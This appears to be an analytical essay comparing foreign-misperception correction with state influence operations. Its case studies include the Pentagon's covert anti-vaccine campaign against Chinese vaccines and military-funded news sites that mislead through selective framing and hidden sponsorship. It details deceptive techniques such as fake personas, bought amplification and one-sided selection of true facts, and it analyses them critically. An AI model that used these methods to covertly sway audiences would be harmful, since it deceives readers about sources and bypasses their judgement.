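The participants watched what the researchers gave them, but most people never choose to watch Chinese state television, so the effect outside an experiment is probably much smaller. More importantly for correction programmes, the method works for whoever uses it, and a selective video about China's economic growth can persuade as well as a correction can.

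American research for the military suggests the same. NSI (2021), a research company, tested messages in six scenarios on 223 people in the United States whose backgrounds resembled those of audiences in Taiwan and southeastern Europe. The United States started with a better reputation than its rivals, though it was only narrowly ahead of China in the southeastern European group. Propaganda showing the United States in a bad light worked in every scenario that tested it. However, people living in the United States are an imperfect substitute for the foreign audiences, and 223 people is a small sample to divide among six scenarios.

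Even when a message reaches its audience, people may not draw the lesson an outsider would expect. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal barely reached the area around Dresden. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this gap in coverage and formerly secret surveys to estimate the broadcasts' effect. East Germans who could watch were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its communist government. They watched mainly for entertainment, and the programmes seem to have made life under the regime more bearable. Regional patterns in applications to leave the country fitted this result. West German broadcasters made the programmes for their own viewers and were not trying to correct anyone's beliefs, so the study did not test a correction campaign. But it gives governments a reason not to assume that access to free media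 will turn people against their rulers.

Another approach is to change how people imagine the other side. In *Interpersonal Expression of Anti-Foreign Sentiment*, Li and Shi ran the same survey simultaneously in the United States and China. In the control group, about 65 percent of Chinese respondents had an unfavourable view of the United States, and about 59 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China. Li and Shi told other respondents that a counterpart in the other country would see their answers. Some of these respondents also learned personal details, such as that the counterpart liked chocolate ice cream, and others learned whether the counterpart liked or disliked the respondent's country.

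Respondents gave more favourable answers when they had a counterpart, and also when they learned personal details about that person. They became warmer if they heard that their counterpart liked their country, and much colder if they heard that the counterpart disliked it. Li and Shi conclude that personal contact could reduce hostility and that aggressive diplomacy probably increases it. Politeness may explain part of the improvement, since people tend to be kinder about a country when someone from it will read what they write. Because nobody's factual beliefs had to change here either, the study supports exchange programmes more than corrections.

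Much hostile content also contains nothing to correct. During the 2026 war, Iranian embassies mocked American threats on X, and supporters of Iran made AI videos of a Lego-style Donald Trump losing the war. Official Iranian accounts on X received roughly 900 million views in the first fifty days, according to Jessica Brandt's *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Brandt, who used to lead the American intelligence community's work on foreign influence, cautions that views do not prove persuasion, and writes that "you can't fact-check a joke." A viewer can know that the Lego videos are invented and still think less of the United States after watching them.

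### Whether changing beliefs changes what states do

Correcting a foreign public's false belief reduces the danger only if people also change their attitude to the campaign's sponsor, the new attitude reaches their government, and the government acts on it. Each step can fail. For example, a study of the Iraq War discussed in Flynn and colleagues' review showed that people can accept new facts about a war without changing their minds about whether it was wise.

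The best evidence on the later steps concerns the same war. *In Search of Soft Power* (Goldsmith and Horiuchi, 2012) compares public opinion of American foreign policy in 58 countries with what their governments did in 2003. Countries whose publics thought better of American policy committed more troops to Iraq, even after controlling for military and economic ties. The effect was large for troops but small for votes at the United Nations and for policy towards the International Criminal Court, which few members of the public follow. This suggests that foreign opinion matters to governments mainly when the public cares about the issue. But the study compares countries at a single time, so something else may have shaped both opinion and policy.

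Public opposition in another country can disrupt a government's military plans. On 1 March 2003 Turkey's parliament voted on whether to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The vote was 264 to 250 in favour with 19 abstentions, three votes short of the required majority, and the United States had to change its plans. Most Turks opposed the war, which clearly made it harder for members of parliament to vote yes. But their opposition was a judgement about a war that the American government was justifying with false claims about Iraqi weapons, not a misperception. A correction programme would have had little to correct, and one that changed their minds anyway would have been persuasion on a question of policy.

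Foreign public opinion has less effect on security where the public has little power. The rulers who ended Niger's agreement with the United States had taken power in a coup and did not need to win an election. Public anger may still have mattered, because military rulers want popular support, but it is unclear whether an outside government could have kept its base by improving its reputation among ordinary people in Niger.

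An armed group needs only a few recruits from a large population, so polls would be a poor guide to whether a campaign to change beliefs has reduced recruitment. The campaign could shift average opinion by several points without persuading the potential recruits, who are often the least willing to trust its sponsor. It could also persuade them and leave the average unchanged.

Measurement is a problem for the whole field. Kersaint (2014), in *Exploring Public Diplomacy 2.0*, spent three months comparing the Facebook and Twitter accounts of the German and American embassies in London in 2011, when the two governments disagreed about a tax on financial transactions. Both embassies mainly repeated official positions, and she concluded that the effects of such work can hardly be assessed because reliable measurement tools do not exist. Researchers have since become much better at measuring changes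 in attitude, but they still rarely follow a campaign from a corrected belief to a decision by a foreign government, the result a security argument depends on.

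## How correcting a misperception differs from an influence operation

A correction programme and an influence operation can have the same aim, such as making a foreign public trust the sponsor more, and both can succeed. The last premise of the security argument, that the means are acceptable, therefore depends partly on how the two differ. Platforms, AI companies, the European Union and armed forces have all written relevant definitions. One way to compare the definitions is to apply each to an innocent case in which an embassy posts accurate corrections of a rumour under its own name.

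### What the existing definitions cover

Facebook's *Threat Report*, from 2021, defined influence operations as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal". The embassy coordinates its posts and has a strategic goal, so whether it is running an influence operation depends on whether its posts "manipulate or corrupt" public debate. The company enforced a narrower rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which requires fake accounts. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, the company chose this rule because deceptive campaigns reuse real posts, and real people unknowingly share memes that the operators made. A rule about content would punish those people along with the operators.

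Meta, Facebook's parent company, has kept this approach. Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy prohibits using fake accounts and pages to deceive people about who is behind them, whatever the content or ideology. The embassy would comply with this rule even if its posts were false. The policy makes one exception, which is based on content. Governments that have blocked social media for a sustained period may not use their official accounts to deny an attack on another state's territory that violates the UN Charter, even though those accounts don't hide who runs them.

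OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Because it includes intentions, this definition could also cover an embassy that signs its posts but hides why it is posting. OpenAI reported in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) that it had banned accounts, probably from China, that had joined an American debate about data centres. The accounts argued that data centres raise families' electricity bills. OpenAI called the debate legitimate but objected that the operators hid their identities and motives. OpenAI has a stake in that debate because it needs data centres, which is a good reason for it to judge identity rather than opinion.

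Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is broader. Customers may not use the company's models to spread misleading information, conceal who sponsors a message meant to influence the public, or misrepresent how many people hold a view. They also may not offer products that use manipulative techniques to distort behaviour "by impairing decision-making". The embassy would also comply with these rules. However, Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, so a government's terms could differ from the public ones.

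The European Union uses the category "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI). Its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), proposed the definition in *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021). To qualify, an activity must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and must threaten values, procedures or political processes. Such activity is mostly legal. The content does not have to be false, according to EU DisinfoLab's checklist for analysts, *Part 1* (2026). The EEAS also counts activity by bodies with direct and public links to a government, so having a visible sponsor does not exempt an activity. Of about 3,000 channels that the EEAS (2026) mapped in its latest annual report, 9.5 percent were official or state-controlled.

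The embassy should still fall outside the category, because the latest EEAS definition of an incident requires an intent to deceive. But analysts have to infer intent, and one item on the checklist is whether a campaign criticises the core values of EU societies. Honest foreign criticism could meet that condition, so its protection depends mainly on the requirement of manipulation.

Military definitions are much broader. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Strategic Communications*, British strategic communication advances national interests by using defence to influence "the attitudes, beliefs and behaviours of audiences". A truthful, signed correction by a British defence attaché fits that definition. A UK Ministry of Defence guide (2023) includes both military public affairs and psychological operations in NATO's "information operations", so the term covers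 a press officer who answers a reporter's question truthfully. Although platforms use similar words to describe an offence, an official who admits to running "information operations" has not necessarily admitted to deceiving anyone.

### Five questions

Platforms concentrate on identity partly because they can examine accounts more easily than they can settle facts. Anyone judging a government programme needs to ask about more than that:

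1. Are the claims accurate?
2. Is the sponsor named where the audience sees the message?
3. Is the apparent support real?
4. Does the programme also correct errors that favour the sponsor?
5. Does it give people reasons, or work around their judgement?

Accuracy covers what a message implies as well as what it states. "We have no plan to attack" can be sincere and still mislead people if a written plan exists. The question about the sponsor includes where the name appears because few readers click through to an "About" page. This is the problem with the news sites that the Pentagon has funded. The question about support matters because people treat the number of supporters as evidence. If one office runs 300 accounts, it looks to readers as if 300 people agree.

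None of the definitions above includes the fourth question. Suppose people in country B believe that country A's air strikes killed 900 civilians, when they killed 400, and that A gave them $500 million in aid, when it gave $200 million. If A corrects only the death toll, every statement it makes is true, but people in B end up with a better opinion of A than the facts support. Few governments will pay to tell foreigners that they have been less generous than people think. A more realistic standard is for governments to let their own broadcasters report unwelcome facts, as when Americans spoke candidly to foreign audiences about Watergate.

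Some of the questions matter more than others. A programme that is accurate, openly attributed and one-sided is ordinary public diplomacy, and readers can allow for its bias because they know who is behind it. They cannot do this if the sponsor knowingly lies, hides its identity, invents supporters or bypasses their judgement. Any one of these makes a programme an influence operation, even if the rest of it is accurate.

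### Persuasion and manipulation

Every persuader wants to change minds, and many appeal to emotion, so neither is enough to make persuasion manipulative. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the American philosopher Robert Noggle starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can meet or fall short of certain ideals. A belief should fit the evidence, for example, and fear should fit the danger. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of these ideals as the person doing the influencing sees them. A health ministry that warns of an epidemic in alarming words is therefore manipulating people if it thinks the danger is slight and wants them to panic anyway, but not if it thinks alarm is the right response.

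*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. The paper distinguishes this from persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's ability to deliberate and choose, and from coercion, which takes away the acceptable choices. This suggests checking whether a message would still work if its sponsor explained what it was doing. A chart of accident figures would still work, but a message that the sponsor timed to reach people when they were lonely or frightened probably would not.

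Noggle's account and the hidden-influence account sometimes disagree. Suppose an embassy openly posts gruesome pictures to make readers more afraid than it believes they should be. This is manipulation on Noggle's account, but it may not be hidden influence, since readers can see what the embassy is doing. If a programme instead uses a private profile of each reader to pick the one true fact most likely to move that person, the influence is hidden, but it is less clear that the reader's beliefs fall short of any ideal. A government that wants to be sure it is persuading people rather than manipulating them should pass both tests.

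### Two thought experiments

Country A has built a factory in country B, where a rumour has spread that the factory's waste water is poisonous. Independent laboratories have found the water safe. Country A publishes the same accurate paragraph twice, once under its embassy's name and once as a post by a nurse who supposedly lives beside the river but was invented by a contractor.

The two texts are equally accurate, but they should affect a reader differently if the reader knows nothing about the laboratories and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the water is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real nurse with no stake in the matter would call the water safe 80 percent of the time if it was safe and 20 percent of the time if it was not. Her post should raise the reader's estimate to 80 percent. The embassy wants the factory to stay open, so it would call the water safe 95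 percent of the time if it was safe and 85 percent of the time if it was not. Its post should raise the estimate to only about 53 percent.

The invented nurse therefore moves the reader 27 points further than the embassy does, entirely because the reader believes she exists. The reader ends up closer to the truth, but the invention would have been just as persuasive if the water had been poisonous. The embassy could have been more convincing honestly by linking to the laboratory results.

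In the other case, a health official in A posts under her own name that a new disease spreads mainly by touch. She and most experts believe this, but a year later the evidence shows that the disease spreads through the air. Her post misinformed people abroad, but it was not an influence operation. EU DisinfoLab's checklist explicitly excludes people who share false information they believe. Noggle's account also clears her, because she was trying to give people a belief she thought was correct.

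Her signature still helps, because readers know who made the mistake and she can reach the same audience with a correction. If she learns of the new evidence but leaves the old post up because it suits her ministry, she is no longer sincerely mistaken. A programme can meet the accuracy test in March and fail it in September with the same text, because the evidence has changed.

### The hidden campaign against China's vaccines

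In March 2020 Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that an American service member might have brought Covid-19 to Wuhan. Chinese intelligence operatives used fake accounts to promote a similar story about an American army laboratory, according to the US Justice Department. The United States had good reason to correct these claims. The Pentagon instead ran a secret anti-vaccine campaign to undermine China, and that campaign fails all five questions. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) reconstructed it from interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, contractors, analysts and researchers.

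General Jonathan Braga, who commanded American special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed Washington to respond to China. He wanted people in the region to understand where Covid-19 came from, but also to doubt the vaccines China was offering. The Philippines was a particular worry because its president, Rodrigo Duterte, had asked Xi Jinping for early access to Chinese vaccines and promised in the same speech not to challenge China in the South China Sea. Washington was vaccinating Americans first and had little to offer instead. A senior officer told Reuters that "what was left to us was to throw shade on China's."

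At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected to the operation in video calls with the Pentagon. They argued that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear or anger. One former official recalled saying, "We're stooping lower than the Chinese." Another asked whether the operation was worth the risk when relations with Manila were already fragile. Such objections might once have stopped it in peacetime, because the military needed embassy officials' approval. But in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass diplomats when acting against China and Russia.

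The campaign began in the spring of 2020. Soldiers and contractors ran it from a psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that posed as Filipinos and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". The accounts had tens of thousands of followers. They called Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines fake, and one post, translated by Reuters, said the vaccine "might be a rat killer".

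US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, ran its own version for Muslim audiences, claiming that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and were therefore forbidden under Islamic law. One image showed a Chinese flag hiding pigs from women in hijabs. In an internal investigation, X traced more than 150 fake accounts to Central Command and its contractors in Tampa.

Some doubts about the vaccine were reasonable. In 2020 its maker, Sinovac, was still testing it, and the American vaccines later proved more effective. But Sinovac said it used no pig products, and many Islamic authorities held that Muslims could take even a vaccine that contained them, to save lives. The World Health Organization approved the vaccine, and in 2022 called it safe and effective for adults. The WHO's summary of a large Brazilian trial, quoted by Common Dreams, said two doses were 51 percent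 effective against illness with symptoms and 100 percent against hospitalisation. A signed American programme could have reported both the weaker protection and the strong protection against severe disease.

The campaign also bypassed people's judgement. A senior officer told Reuters that the planners had not considered public health and were looking for ways to "drag China through the mud". They tried to make people afraid without asking whether the fear was warranted, which is manipulation on Noggle's account.

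Nobody knows how much harm the American posts did. Reuters could not establish how many people saw them or whether anyone died because of them. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a target of 70 million, and Duterte threatened to jail people who refused. But many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines because of concerns about a dengue vaccine introduced there in 2016, and many distrusted China over its conduct in the South China Sea. The posts probably reinforced these doubts, but the vaccination figures do not show by how much.

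In the summer of 2020, Facebook warned the Pentagon that Facebook employees had easily identified the military's fake accounts. The military promised to stop spreading Covid propaganda but kept spreading it. After President Biden took office, Facebook executives complained to his National Security Council, which ordered the military to stop all anti-vaccine messaging by spring 2021. Some anti-vaccine posts continued through April, and other deceptive messages about Covid continued into the summer.

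In late 2021 a Pentagon review also uncovered messages about social and political issues that, according to a senior defence official, came nowhere near serving a legitimate military purpose. The Pentagon later withdrew parts of Esper's order, required commanders to work closely with American diplomats and restricted messages aimed at whole populations. A person with direct knowledge of the review said it criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue clandestine influence work for the military.

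The official statements that followed are hard to reconcile. Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) describes a document dated 25 June that records the American response to Manila. The Pentagon admitted that its messages to Filipinos had questioned the safety and efficacy of Sinovac's vaccine. It conceded "some missteps", called the campaign "misaligned with our priorities" and said the messages had ended in August 2021. Yet a Pentagon spokesman, Pete Nguyen, said an initial review had found the military "not responsible" for the Philippine posts that Reuters had published. He declined to say whether contractors had run the accounts behind them.

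Both statements could be true if contractors wrote the posts. The evidence linking accounts to Central Command is stronger, because X used technical data to trace them to Tampa. Reuters linked the Philippine accounts to the Pentagon by matching them to former officials' descriptions, and X confirmed that they belonged to a coordinated network. But the admission to Manila confirms that the military ran a campaign of this kind in the Philippines.

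### Real articles behind a false front

An influence operation can also rely mostly on genuine material. In August 2018 researchers exposed an Iranian network called the International Union of Virtual Media. Its websites republished articles from Iranian state outlets such as the broadcaster Press TV, often without naming the source. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, compared it to a laundromat for Tehran's messages. Working newsrooms had published the articles, though they were slanted towards Iran's view of the Middle East. Readers of Press TV's own site could judge its articles as the output of an Iranian state broadcaster, but the network often removed the information its readers needed to do the same.

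The Iranian embassies that mocked American threats on X in 2026 posted cruder material than the network did, but unlike the network, they disclosed who was behind it.

The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 used even more respectable content. Its "International Burke Institute" claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, including an article from Cambridge University Press. The site attributed one article on migration to an Australian professor of food science. It also published an index of national "sovereignty" that presented Russia favourably, and the stolen scholarship made the index look like research. A fact-checker examining each article separately might have found little wrong except the authors' names. The audience was small. A typical Telegram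 channel had 10,000 to 20,000 followers, and most other posts got few views.

### Whether the difference is only who is speaking

Governments do call their own messages "correction" and a rival's "influence operations", but the five questions apply regardless of nationality. An American campaign fails all five. China's public list of Blinken's "falsehoods" passes the question about the sponsor, because the Foreign Ministry put its name on it, although most of the claims it disputes are not plain matters of fact.

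The sceptic has a stronger point about who applies the questions. The EEAS attributed 29 percent of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025 to Russia and 6 percent to China, and left the rest unattributed. The service says it does not cover all regions or languages, so its figures cannot show whether other governments behave better. On the known facts, the Pentagon's vaccine campaign would meet the EU's definition, because it was foreign, coordinated, intentional and manipulative, and it threatened public health programmes in the countries it reached.

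The difference is also more than who is speaking. When readers cannot check a claim themselves, the speaker's identity is much of their evidence, as the invented nurse shows. Hiding it therefore changes what they have reason to believe, even if every word stays the same.

### Secrecy to protect local voices

Some people would be in danger if their government learned that a foreign state had paid them. According to the EEAS, Russia has used its laws on foreign agents, extremism, treason and terrorism against more than 1,000 people and organisations, with penalties that include asset freezes and long prison sentences. A Russian journalist who accepts foreign money to report accurately on the war has good reason to hide the payment.

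But this is mainly a reason to hide the journalist, not the sponsor. A website can state that a foreign government pays for it and withhold its writers' names. The case is harder when naming the sponsor would itself identify people, for example because only three reporters in a town could have written the story. Secrecy then protects a real person who holds the view and has evidence for it. The people running the programme can still answer the questions about accuracy, real support and reasons, and an independent body could check their answers in private.

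The need to protect speakers does not justify the vaccine campaign, because its Filipino personas were invented. Reuters reported that since about 2010 the military has also used fake accounts to amplify sympathetic local voices, some of whom it secretly paid. The argument does not easily justify this practice either, because although the speakers were real, the military faked the support they seemed to have.

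The exposure of a secret operation can also endanger local people who had no part in it. The CIA once used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. After the ruse became known, some Pakistanis turned against an unrelated polio campaign and attacked its health workers.

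## A hard case: the Pentagon-funded news sites

The American military has paid for foreign-language news websites since 2008, and one command described its sites as a way to fight misinformation. The sites disclose their US government funding, but usually on a page that few readers open. Many of their articles are accurate, which makes the sites hard to classify as either correction programmes or influence operations.

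### The Trans-Regional Web Initiative

In 2008 U.S. Special Operations Command, which directs the American military's commando units, asked contractors to help run a set of news websites called the Trans-Regional Web Initiative. The contract called for two to twelve "synchronized influence websites", and General Dynamics won about $10.1 million to run them for the first year, according to The Register (2009). Local freelancers wrote articles for the ten sites that followed, according to The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations*.

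The two African sites, Magharebia and Sabahi, published regional news alongside sport and lifestyle articles. Their stated purpose was to "fight misinformation and inaccurate information" from extremist websites, according to Benjamin Benson, a spokesman for the military's Africa Command, quoted in FCW's *DOD shutters two 'influence' websites covering Africa* (2015). A Pentagon memo described a wider purpose, to "influence the perceptions, attitudes, and subsequent behavior" of chosen foreign audiences in support of American policy.

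These two purposes conflict when the facts embarrass a partner government. On 12 September 2011 another of the sites, Central Asia Online, published an article headlined "Uzbekistan fights terror, not religion, analysts say", which relied on members of state-approved religious groups. The next day the State Department listed Uzbekistan as a country "of particular concern" for religious freedom. A reader who trusted the article would have moved further from what American diplomats believed. Kucera, a journalist at Eurasianet, described the site's coverage of Uzbekistan as clumsily uncritical. *When Military Public Relations Professionals Enter the News Business*, a study of the initiative's site for southeastern Europe, found that the site excelled as public relations but was flawed as news.

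There was little evidence that the sites worked. Magharebia drew about 6,500 visitors a day and Sabahi 1,400. Benson said that Sabahi had sown discord within the Somali armed group al-Shabaab, whose members used its articles in arguments on Twitter. That suggests some militants read the site, but not that any changed their minds or left the group.

The White House wanted to keep the initiative, which it described as the Pentagon's only coordinated online effort against extremist propaganda, according to Roll Call's *White House Wants to Keep Pentagon Propaganda Websites* (2013). Congress still ended the initiative's funding in the defence act for the 2014 fiscal year, except for $2 million to close it and move some of its capabilities elsewhere. The armed services committees doubted that the sites were effective, and lawmakers suggested that agencies outside the military might be better suited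 to the work.

The Pentagon interpreted the ban narrowly. According to a memo from its policy office, Congress had ended one programme at Special Operations Command but had not stopped other commanders from running psychological operations online. The regional commands took over the sites. Magharebia and Sabahi went offline in February 2015, but Central Command kept the sites for Iraq, the Gulf and Central Asia, and General Dynamics continued to operate them.

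### Renamed sites and invented readers

Central Command's sites later changed their names. Al-Shorfa became Al-Mashareq, Mawtani became Diyaruna, and Central Asia Online split into Caravanserai, Salaam Times and Pakistan Forward, according to DiResta. The sites still identified Central Command as their sponsor, usually on their About pages, but not in the social media posts that led most readers to the articles.

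In July and August 2022 Twitter and Meta removed accounts that had used deceptive methods to promote pro-Western narratives in the Middle East and Central Asia. The companies gave data on the accounts to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published their analysis as *Unheard Voice* (2022), co-written by DiResta. The Twitter data contained 299,566 tweets from 146 accounts. Some of these openly belonged to the old web initiative. The rest were part of a series of covert campaigns that used invented people, computer-generated faces and sham news outlets over almost five years.

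The sham outlets sometimes promoted the real sites. One sham outlet, Stengazeta, kept a page of links, and all but one led to Caravanserai, which truthfully named its sponsor. Another, Vostochnaya Pravda, claimed to debunk myths and share "absolute facts" about Central Asia, while its operators lied about who they were. The network also spread wild rumours, such as a claim that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing.

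Few people responded. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19 percent of the covert accounts on all platforms had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data openly declared a connection to the US military. Those accounts may have had other advantages, such as being older or better funded, but the comparison does not support the idea that the military must hide its role to find an audience.

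Neither company publicly named an organisation behind the covert accounts. Meta gave their country of origin as the United States, and Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain. The researchers found only slight links between the open and covert accounts and could not establish how they were related. The evidence for a Pentagon connection comes from later reporting. A senior defence official told Reuters that the military's review of its secret messaging intensified after Stanford's researchers flagged some of the same accounts.

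In September 2022 Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, ordered the commands that run online psychological operations to give a full account of their activities by October. Officials at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon had objected to the methods, according to The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare*. DiResta writes that, besides false claims, they worried that fake personas could damage American credibility even when the information was true.

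Little of what followed is public. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Special Operations Command's Joint Military Information Support Operations* (2023) examined the military's web operations centre, but the full report is classified. One visible change was that the surviving sites stopped naming Central Command. Their About pages instead described them as products of "an international media organization" that is "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government".

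### The sites found in 2026

In April 2026 The Intercept found the same wording on two sites that had launched in 2023, Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News. The two also shared design features with the older sites, including the image that appears when a link is broken. DiResta examined the code and found a larger network, whose pages carry labels numbered from gc_1 to gc_9. She confirmed seven sites, but numbers 2 and 5 remain unidentified.

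| Site | Languages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Fassel | Arabic, English | Iran, the Houthis, Hamas, Gaza, Gulf security |
| Pishtaz News | Farsi, English | Iran's military, economy and repression |
| Entorno Diario (now closed) | Spanish, English, Portuguese | China's role in Latin America |
| Kontur Novosti | Russian | Criticism of the Kremlin, support for Ukraine |
| GlobalWatch | Several, including Ukrainian, Tagalog and Korean | Security and defence |
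| BlueShift News | English | Space |
| Focus News | Several | Indo-Pacific security, economics and diplomacy, and China |

Two other findings connect this network to the military's earlier sites. Four of the network's seven sites share a Google tracking identifier with Al-Mashareq, which had named Central Command as its sponsor. The information technology arm of General Dynamics, which won the original contract, was running Google advertisements for all seven.

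Advertising probably explains the network's reach. Posts by the sites' main accounts on X received more than 67 million views. Entorno Diario alone had more than 56 million from 227 posts, or about 247,000 each. Its English-language mirror published similar content and received 2,426 views from 135 posts, or about 18 each. Views of the sites' posts would rise into the hundreds of thousands and then fall to almost nothing, as they would if an advertiser started and stopped paying. X has no comprehensive public archive of advertisements, so DiResta had to infer the ad purchases from this pattern. She looked for other explanations but found only a few dozen outside accounts sharing the links and no obvious network of bots.

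Buying views differs from inventing supporters, because the people who liked or challenged the posts appear to have been real. Views are weak evidence of influence, since a view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen. When The Intercept checked, Al-Fassel had about 2,400 followers on X and Pishtaz News had 132, and many of these looked like spam accounts.

DiResta suggests that the 2022 review may have prompted the change from fake people to paid advertising. The timing fits, but the contractors also had a simpler reason to change, since the fake people had attracted almost no readers.

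### How accurate articles misled

DiResta recovered 553 Entorno Diario articles published between July 2023 and September 2025. About 70 percent mentioned China or Chinese entities, and none appeared to portray Chinese involvement in Latin America favourably. Roughly a third of the 553 articles came from the news agency Agence France-Presse.

She then checked 42 articles that had circulated on X, reviewing them herself and with two language models. Most of the events had happened, and most quotations and statistics had traceable sources. The audits found one major factual error, in which an article confused Colombia's Gulf Clan with Mexico's Gulf Cartel. The 42 were not a random sample, so the other 511 might be more or less accurate. But the result is good evidence that Entorno Diario did not usually fabricate its articles.

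Its articles misled readers mainly by how they selected and arranged facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies are building 50 projects in a region and other foreign companies are building 100, and that a fifth of each group is late. A site could report all ten late Chinese projects and none of the 20 others. Every article would be true, but a reader who relied on the site would wrongly conclude that Chinese companies are less reliable than their competitors.

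Placing two facts side by side can also suggest a causal link that nobody has shown. One Entorno Diario article connected the murder of a woman in Bogotá with the Hospital de Usme, which the Chinese company PowerChina was more than two years late in building. The woman had stab wounds and went to a hospital further away. The murder and the delay were both real. But to blame the delay for her death, a reader would have to know that the new hospital could have treated her, that she would have survived the shorter journey, and that PowerChina was responsible for the delay. To draw any lesson about China, the reader would also need to know whether Chinese builders are late more often than others.

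Some headlines overstated what the articles reported. One announced "links" between China and dissidents from the Colombian rebel group FARC. The article described a seizure of coltan, a metal ore, that had passed through a chain of intermediaries and was presumably headed to a Chinese buyer. Other articles presented events from different years without mentioning the gap.

Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News seem to have been less careful with facts. In April 2026 Al-Fassel reported Iranian threats against the American University of Beirut but omitted that they followed repeated American and Israeli strikes on Iranian schools. It also described Yemen's Houthis as "crippled" and able to offer Iran only verbal support, a day before they launched cruise missiles at Israel. The Intercept chose these examples to make a case against the sites, so they do not show how often the sites were wrong. Nobody has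 published an audit of these sites like the one of Entorno Diario.

### The sponsor on the About page

Semi-overt disclosure means naming the sponsor only where few people will look. Revie (2015) examined the original web initiative in *Contemporary Conflict and the Online Information Environment*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bath. According to The Intercept, he argued that its sites used journalism as camouflage, because most readers never open an About page to find out who pays. The military could therefore claim full transparency while "putting the onus onto the user to inform themselves about the source".

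His argument applies more strongly to the newer sites. The original sites acknowledged the military, whereas the newer ones mention only the US government, in wording that would fit Voice of America equally well. Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News had no disclosure on Instagram, although Meta's policy requires labels on state media. On YouTube, viewers had to expand a section of the channel page to find the disclosure. Meta also flagged several of the network's advertisements for lacking a required disclaimer.

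Leaving out the sponsor's name matters more when a site misleads by choosing which stories to run. A reader in Lima who knows that Entorno Diario belongs to the American military will expect bad news about China and infer little from the absence of good news. If she thinks it is an ordinary regional newspaper, she may reasonably conclude that there was no good news to report.

Telling people things their governments hide is a good reason to publish in Farsi, and protecting writers is a good reason to withhold their names, but neither justifies hiding the sponsor. Defenders of the sites could cite both reasons. Pishtaz News, for instance, ran advertisements about internet shutdowns and economic distress in Iran, and some writers may use pseudonyms for their safety.

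### What users asked Grok

Some people who saw the posts were suspicious. One asked in Spanish who was paying to promote a post, and a Farsi speaker said Pishtaz News seemed "strangely promoted". DiResta counted about 31 replies in which Grok, the AI assistant on X, checked Entorno Diario's claims for 24 users, who asked about mining, deforestation, malware and alleged Chinese espionage from Cuba.

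In the replies that DiResta reviewed, Grok assessed the claims one at a time and never identified the sites as US-funded. A user who asked three times whether Al-Fassel was "Zionist" had noticed a slant but suspected the wrong country. Users who added a Community Note to one Entorno Diario post blamed bot farms run by government defenders. Across the network, DiResta found only one user who identified the American funding.

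These users were a tiny fraction of the audience, and people who ask for a fact-check are probably more sceptical than most. But their experience shows a limit of checking claims one by one. A correct answer to "is this true?" about the Bogotá article could confirm both the murder and the delay, but it would not reveal that the site never published favourable stories about China, or that an American military contractor was advertising it.

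### La Tilde

In June, Biddle (2026) reported on another site, La Tilde, in *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America*. The site, which was still unfinished, publishes in Spanish and English and mixes personal finance advice with praise for American military operations. One article calls the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "The Perfect Operation". The site has the same disclosure as Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News, behind a small link at the bottom of the page.

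La Tilde has no bylines and names no staff, although it claims to employ dozens of freelance reporters and content creators. A promotional video shows signs of AI generation, including a newspaper with a garbled headline. The Intercept also ran articles through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified several in both languages as partly or entirely machine-written. Such tools sometimes mistake human writing for AI, so this is weaker evidence than the video. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Atlantic Council, called the site shoddy but said AI would let the military move its campaigns to new targets much faster.

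### What the commands said

The sites disclose that the US government funds them. Nobody has established publicly which command ordered the network that DiResta found, who controls its editorial choices or who approved it. The advertising shows that General Dynamics promoted the sites, but not who instructed the company. Al-Fassel, Pishtaz News, Central Command and the Defense Department did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment. Brooking thinks Central Command is probably responsible for Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News.

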